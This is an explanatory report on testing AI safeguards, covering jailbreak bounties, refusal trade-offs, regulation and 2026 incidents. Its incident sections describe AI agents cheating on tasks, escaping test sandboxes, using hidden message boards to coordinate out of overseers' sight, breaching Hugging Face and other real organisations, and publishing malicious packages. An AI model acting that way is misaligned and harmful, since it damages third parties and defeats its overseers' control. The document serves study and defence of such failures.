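Clearer instructions take less work, and they help. Kouremetis found that a strict warning against cheating, with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning. Instructions are a reasonable first step for low-stakes work, but they are poor protection when an agent has access to something like a bank account.

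Narrower permissions work regardless of why the model acts as it does or whether it treats the situation as a test. In the cache scenario, limiting the agent to deleting its own team's files would have prevented it from deleting the other team's. But it would also have prevented the agent from clearing out another team's unneeded files, which may have been the reason for using an agent.

Permissions are less useful when the misconduct happens inside work that the agent has to do. Taking away permission to edit the test files would not have stopped Vaid's agents, because they could cheat within their own programs. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn their team before the work is accepted. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did when it was already marked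 as accepted.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting other people's files. It adds delay, and it fails if people approve requests without reading them, as the staff of the imaginary benefits office did with 200 drafts a day. An agent should ask only about the few actions that could do serious damage, and give the person enough information to decide. In the cache scenario, a person would probably be quick to approve a request to "delete 9,100 MB of old files", but not if the agent said which team was still using the file.

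## Testing whether the safeguards work

After a developer adds safeguards, it has to attack the model again in the form that customers will get. With the refusals, filters and account checks all running, testers try to get the same dangerous help as before.

A jailbreak is an input that gets around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help at many steps, so a method that keeps working matters more than a single answer that gets past one safeguard.

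### How much testing is enough

Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how they plan to release the model. The measure names two kinds of pressure, jailbreaking and further training that undoes the safeguards. The second matters most for models with published weights.

Appendix 3.3 ties the amount of testing to how much the release decision depends on each safeguard. Suppose one model can't manage any step of the hospital attack. If its hacking filter failed completely, the hospital would be hardly worse off, so a light check is enough. A second model manages three of the four steps, and its developer wants to release it on the grounds that a filter blocks that kind of help. The decision depends on the filter, so the developer should spend weeks attacking it. Testers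 must also consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has already got round it, and how likely it is to weaken later.

The principle is sensible, but the Code sets no pass mark or minimum number of testing hours. Each company also judges for itself how much it relies on each safeguard. A company with five layers of protection could argue that no single layer is crucial and test them all lightly.

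Layered safeguards protect less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Suppose a product has three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests get through all three, but if the same requests get past every layer, 10% do. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. It also tests the model and safeguards together, which is the only way to measure how often the layers miss the same requests.

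### The UK institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute published a procedure for this kind of testing, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. It starts with the developer stating what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. If a usage policy forbids customers to carry out cyberattacks, for example, the matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent customers from using the model for them. For the hospital scenario, the developer could set the testable requirement that a gang with the skills, money and time in its plan can't get the model to complete three of the four steps.

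The developer then lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers from getting access. Maintenance safeguards, such as a team that repairs newly reported weaknesses, keep the others working. Protection against theft of the model is a separate matter.

In the third step, the developer gathers evidence by attacking the whole system and its parts, running fixed sets of harmful requests, and using automated attacks. AISI wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and writes a justification that outsiders can criticise.

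Writing the requirement first prevents a developer from tailoring it to the test results. The last step is the hardest because no formula converts test results into a yes-or-no decision. To help with this decision, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Outside testers need more access than an attacker would have. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so testers could attack the others separately. If testers fail even with this help, that is much better evidence that the safeguards work than if they had failed using the ordinary product. However, any weakness they do find may be one that an outsider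 would take far longer to discover.

### Anthropic's public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one of the largest public tests of a safeguard. These classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, has Claude generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples. Anthropic later adopted ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out serious uplift, and those protections also filter inputs and outputs.

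Anthropic first offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. In February 2025, after improving the system, the company invited the public to try to make it answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons.

| | Earlier bounty | Public challenge |
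|---|---|---|
| People | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated time spent | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| People who got detailed answers to all of them | Not reported | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's public challenge, but four people did in the last two days. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could truthfully have reported that nobody had succeeded. This is a good reason to distrust any short test in which nobody gets past the safeguards.

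The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic judge immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in real use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. But participants had only a week, and a serious attacker can keep going for longer.

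The result also depends on what counts as success. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty had looked only for universal jailbreaks, because a partial one would still expose a worrying gap. The public results support his complaint. Partial failures were common, with 339 people passing the first question and four passing the last. One answer is of little use to a beginner who needs help with everything, but it may be all that a trained chemist is missing. Developers should therefore report the number of partial jailbreaks as well as universal ones.

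In an automated test of 10,000 attacks, the improved filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But if that estimate is right, the filters would cause 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations.

### How long an expert needs

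Testers can also measure a safeguard by how long a skilled person takes to defeat it. UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. Its expert found a universal jailbreak for the earlier model in 10 minutes. The later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

That is real progress, but it covers only two models, and biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives a time of about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other content. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

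More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks most of the variation comes from how much effort companies put into their defences. A developer can't assume that safeguards that were adequate for its last model will be adequate for a more capable one.

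In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. According to The Decoder, it took the institute six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. This is a serious gap because the final version was the one that mattered to the public.

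*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could be broken for far less, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI also tests models for their developers, so it has business ties to the industry it ranks. The $14,000 figure is only a lower limit, but it is less than the imaginary hospital gang's budget.

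Automated attacks have made some of these tests very large. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, one part of the automated testing took 200,000 hours.

Four outside firms also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help, and OpenAI then rated its severity partly by how much of the model's ability remained after the jailbreak. OpenAI's own testers, who had the advantage of seeing the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks. A developer that relied only on the four firms would have missed those weaknesses. OpenAI added protections against what its testers found and continued testing.

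### The cost of blocking the wrong people

A safeguard can withstand every attack and still be bad if it blocks too many legitimate requests. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones would stop 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
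|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | About 50,000 | About 9,950,000 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one in 530 requests this filter blocks is harmful. It would still look excellent in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so developers also need to test filters on ordinary traffic.

A second check can remove most of the mistakes. Suppose a slower, more thorough model reviews only the blocked requests, releases 98% of the legitimate ones and keeps 98% of the harmful ones blocked. About 1,000 legitimate requests would then stay blocked, instead of 50,000, and the system would still stop 93 of the 100 harmful ones. In a similar arrangement that OpenAI uses for Astra, a fast filter picks out conversations on sensitive topics and a reasoning model decides which answers to block.

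Counting blocks per account also helps identify attackers. The filter in the example will block about 19 of 20 harmful requests, while someone who sends 20 ordinary requests has only about a 10% chance of being blocked even once. Repeated blocks are therefore much stronger evidence of bad intent than one block. But a virologist who regularly asks sensitive questions may be blocked nearly as often as an attacker, so a developer that banned accounts automatically would lose some of the people it most wants to help.

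An outside test of Astra shows how stricter safeguards can block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The requests all came from a specialised biology test, so most users would see fewer refusals than these results suggest, but biologists might not.

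The effect on security work is much larger. Defenders often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real, before deciding which flaws to repair first. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed only 2.4% of these tasks with its standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue, a more permissive version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. That version restores nearly all of the lost usefulness, but only for people OpenAI has approved.

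### Are breakable safeguards worth having?

As of December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, so it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

Most would-be attackers aren't determined experts. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a crime. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes, perhaps 500 of them will get that help. If it takes a day of skilled work and several banned accounts, perhaps 10 will. These numbers are invented, but a filter that reduced the number of people getting help by 98% would be well worth having, even if anyone with enough patience could defeat it.

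Safeguards are useful even if they only delay misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so models without good safeguards will eventually have the dangerous abilities that the best models have now. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know an ability is coming but attackers can't easily use it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare.

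This argument is weaker if jailbreaks spread. The institute's expert succeeded in only 10 minutes by using a weakness that was already public. A jailbreak that took one person seven hours to develop could take everyone else ten minutes to repeat, unless the company hears about the weakness and repairs it first. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Developers also dispute how serious reports are and set their own deadlines for repairs. The European Commission's Code helps a little. It forbids signatories to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally forbids them to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

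The argument is also weaker if attackers can simply switch to a rival's model that is just as capable and almost unprotected.

The opposing position is that a developer shouldn't release some abilities at all. In the invented example, ten people still got through despite the 98% reduction. That might be tolerable if each of them committed a fraud, but not if one of them started a pandemic. When a single success would be intolerable and testers keep finding ways through, a filter can't justify giving the ability to the public. The Code allows for this by requiring the company to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model if a risk remains unacceptable.

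Developers can restrict access to an ability without keeping it from everyone. This addresses the main objection to withholding an ability, which is that defenders and researchers lose it while other developers catch up. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to additional vetted defenders. An attacker can steal a vetted person's account, a risk OpenAI includes in its threat model, but a company can watch a few thousand vetted accounts much more closely than a billion ordinary ones.

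Developers can also try to keep a model from learning an ability by filtering its training data. In October 2026, UK AISI found that this worked well for downloadable models of proteins, but that further training might undo the effect.

For most hacking, safeguards that can be broken, combined with vetted access, seem the better choice, because each attack does limited damage and defenders can use the delay to repair their systems. For detailed help with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the second position is more convincing. Delay protects people only if they can use it to prepare, and vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to produce than a software update. A developer should keep that ability away from the general public even if its filter has survived every test so far.

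## Incidents in testing and after release

Developers also learn which safeguards a model needs when it harms people or gets into systems it was never meant to access. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during adversarial tests. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, so containing them depended almost entirely on the test environment.

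### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but could fetch software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to get out of their sandboxes, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

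The agents were supposed to work separately, but they also used the package service as a message board to share passwords and methods and divide up the work. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI later reported that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

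The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because the published version of the test also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's own version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

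OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the package service offline. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board.

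Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about OpenAI's own network led to the investigation that connected the alert to the breach. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had seen the dangerous behaviour before it did serious harm, but lacked an adequate safeguard. It already used programs to monitor models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is probably a little flattering, since OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the incident. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising misconduct in one transcript is much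 easier than raising a useful alarm across millions.

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is given tools in training or testing. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three incidents it found, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

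All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the victim was real, but when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually kept attacking.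 The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

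In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but by September it had changed its view. It replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames the incidents on two faults: the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Accurate instructions would therefore have helped but might not have been enough.

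Anthropic's earlier tests had found milder forms of both faults, but nothing to suggest they could be this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, but it has since added one. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do outside one.

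### Other tests that reached real systems

Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a hacking test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be within the test's scope. This resembles the mistake Opus 4.7 made. According to Axios, Meta has also said that one of its models hacked a real system in a pre-release test.

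In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Preventing these actions through better isolation would therefore have required a different test.

### Safeguards for the tests themselves

Testers need to check that the test environment is isolated, because in Anthropic's case both companies assumed it was. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the set-up before every test. Testers should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Even these checks can fail, as when agents escaped a sandbox OpenAI had tested, through flaws nobody knew about. Testers should treat every service a sandbox connects to as a possible way out.

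A model also needs to know what it is allowed to attack. Human security testers agree on rules of engagement before they start, yet none of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope. The company now wants every prompt to list the targets and permitted actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake, while the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies. Checking that a fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one would also be sensible.

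Anthropic also recommends confirming that each task has a solution, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. But the hardest tasks are often the most informative, and sometimes nobody knows whether they can be solved. In those cases, testers could at least let the agent report that it is stuck and end the run.

A person or an automated monitor has to watch the test while it is running. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough to step in, but the company mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A monitor should also see the network traffic, not just the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the incidents, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. A simple rule that flags any connection to a public address can't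 fail this way because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

Supervising a test is of little use unless staff have a rule for when to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to the right test but let it continue. Under the company's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule for restarting tests should be equally strict. OpenAI resumed its tests in July before the leaders of its response understood that the agents had been communicating.

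Automatic stops will end some harmless runs and could make a model look less capable than it is, so testers should report those runs separately. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But restoring all the usual safeguards would go too far, because the test would no longer measure what an attacker could get out of the model without them.

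### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

The European Commission told Soares that a provider must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a developer has to manage a model's risks while testing it.

The Act's wording complicates this position. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the test was internal and the main model was unreleased.

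The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether the system meets the rules. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an escape into another company's servers, even though a test that ends there seems to have reached the real world.

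The Commission's best argument is probably that other parts of the Act make little sense if duties begin only at release. For example, the duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the computing threshold can arise before training has finished. A developer also has to assess a model's risks before selling it, and a dangerously careless test could count as a failure of that assessment. This argument is fairly strong for a model on its way to the market, but much weaker for a research model that nobody intends to sell, like the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

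Legal experts remain divided over which incidents the EU AI Act requires companies to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the narrower reading is right, the Act has a large gap, because companies usually run their most dangerous tests before release and with the safeguards off. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

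The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews, as cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

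On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would directly test the Commission's reading of the Act.

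### What companies have to report

Under Article 55(1)(c), a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for doing so, counted from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Consequence of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
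| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company that learns late can therefore report late. Another weakness is that some worrying events don't fit any of these rows. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. OpenAI did send the Commission a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

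It filed no such report about RubyGems, a public library of software written in the Ruby programming language. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days from 12 May while it dealt with an attack, and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Willison explains in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) that the clues included tricks the wiki agents had also used and "oai" in many package names.

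OpenAI confirmed its involvement and said the agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. This plays the incident down, because the packages also tried to steal users' access keys, though nobody has established whether they succeeded. The researchers said that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether the Act covers models in training and on how serious an incident has to be, which the Act leaves rather unclear.

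American law requires even less. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets all of these conditions. They also object that a regulator would often need a report to find out whether the conditions were met.

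### Harm after release

Incidents among ordinary users raise a similar question about whether testing missed the harm or the developer knew about it and released the model anyway.

In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of large numbers of real women and of some children. X first limited the feature to paying users and later said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothes.

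Testers can hardly have missed this problem. The requests were plain and needed no jailbreak, and anyone testing an image editor for sexual abuse would have tried something similar within minutes. The Verge had reported the previous August that Grok's video tool made topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Years earlier, OpenAI's testers had checked whether DALL-E 3 would produce sexual images. An obvious safeguard was available, but X promised it only after a public outcry. More adversarial testing would have helped very little unless someone at the company had been obliged to act on the results.

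The Grok case also shows a limit of the EU's approach to general-purpose models. As with child sexual abuse imagery, a company could leave this harm out of its systemic risks because much less advanced models can cause it too, even though that does not reduce the harm to the people in the photographs.

Cyberattacks are a less clear case. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap downloadable models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

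Tests had given ample warning that models could do this. Government testers had been publishing rising hacking scores for months and had estimated how far downloadable models were behind the best closed ones. The safeguards were the weak point, because developers can't filter or monitor the use of downloaded models. To catch resold access, developers also need to test their account checks, because a test that attacks only the model's refusals and filters won't reveal that a criminal can buy somebody else's account. Most of the attacks relied on ordinary weaknesses, so the organisations under attack can provide some of the most useful protection themselves.

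### What incidents reveal, and what they leave out

An incident can involve people and systems that no tester would have thought to include. When Mythos 5 uploaded its package, it had no information that the security company existed. The company's scanner routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware, and it installed this one automatically. A simulated PyPI would have needed an imitation of that scanner to show the same harm. Incidents also test the developer's staff. The people on call looked at the right alert and let the run continue, which no ExploitGym score could have shown in advance.

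Incidents can also reveal behaviour that is too rare for most tests to catch. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, a test of 3,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of including at least one. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so a tester who never used that exercise would have been even more likely to miss the problem.

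Counting incidents is a poor way to measure harm. Testers know how many attempts they made, but nobody knows how many times released models could have caused a similar incident and didn't. Many incidents are also never discovered, or are discovered only long afterwards.

| Incident | When it happened | How the public learned whose model it was |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | From Anthropic, in September |
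| Anthropic's other three | From April 2026 | From Anthropic, on 30 July |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | From outside researchers, in September |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | From outside researchers, in September |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | From OpenAI, on 21 July |

Victims often don't notice an intrusion. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations affected by its first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. RubyGems noticed the attack on it immediately but could not easily tell whose agents were responsible. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them after a rival's disclosure, and its first search missed one.

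The law gives companies little reason to search their records more thoroughly. A deadline that starts when a company learns of its model's involvement is easier to meet if the company never searches, and a company that searches thoroughly will appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

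Harm among ordinary users is probably even harder to count. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it. A hospital that discovers an intruder may learn which flaw the attacker used but not which model found it. Sexualised images of real people are an exception, because the harm is visible in the output, and on X anyone could see which chatbot had made them.

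## Documenting the tests for regulators

A regulator usually learns about a test from the company that ran it. That company chose the scenarios, tools and judge, and it wants to sell the model. A statement such as "we tested the model extensively and found no serious risk" gives the regulator nothing to check, so the company's records need to be detailed enough that someone who wasn't there could find the company's mistakes.

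### What the AI Act requires

*Recital 114* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, explains that companies should evaluate models with systemic risk before release, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain. Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk and has three points:

- the company's evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, its metrics and its method for identifying limitations
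- where applicable, the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, and adaptations of the model such as fine-tuning
- where applicable, the architecture of the system, including how its software components fit together

These points take up about a hundred words in the Act and don't mention the number of attempts, the model version or the judge's accuracy. A company could describe its red team's staff and working methods at length without including any transcripts, and a lenient reader might accept that as a "detailed description".

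### The Model Report

Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report and gives it to the AI Office before releasing a model. The report covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards.

| Part of the Model Report | What the company includes |
|---|---|
| Reasons for release | Why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, what foreseeable conditions would undermine this argument, and whether outsiders influenced the decision |
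| Methods | How the company ran each relevant evaluation, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities |
| Results | All results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, compared across versions and settings, and with human performance where applicable |
| Samples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk |
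| Effect of safeguards | A comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have elicited the model's full ability |
| Testers' resources | The access and other resources that internal and external testers had |
| Safeguards | What each one does, why it is robust enough, and its limitations |
| External reports | Any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows |
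| Next six months | How the company plans to develop the model and its safeguards |

The comparison with and without safeguards is especially useful because a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model has the ability. The conditions that would undermine the argument for release are also useful, because the company has to write them down before it knows whether they will occur. For example, if the argument relies on the model failing at one step of an attack, the company has to reconsider it when a later test shows the model completing that step.

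Five random samples can show the AI Office what the tasks looked like and whether the judge's decisions were sensible, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a model fails in 1% of runs, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.99⁵). The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code lets it ask for "a sufficiently large number" of additional random samples, and it would be wise to do so whenever the argument for release depends heavily on a low failure rate.

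#### Deadlines and updates

| Event | When the AI Office gets the report |
|---|---|
| Release of a model | By the day of release |
| Release with permission to report late | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report straight away |
| Completed update to a report | Within five business days of the company confirming the update |
| One of the company's most capable models stays on the market | An updated report at least every six months |

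The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the company releases the model, so the office may start reading it on the day the public gets access. The company may delay the full report only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but the interim report needs to contain only the reasons for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The detailed test results can follow three weeks later, so until then the regulator would have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence.

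Signatories must also update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument for release no longer holds. New tools, further training, a serious incident or a better testing method could provide such grounds. An incident or near miss involving a rival's model can count if the two models are similar. If a signatory changes its model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before customers get the changed version.

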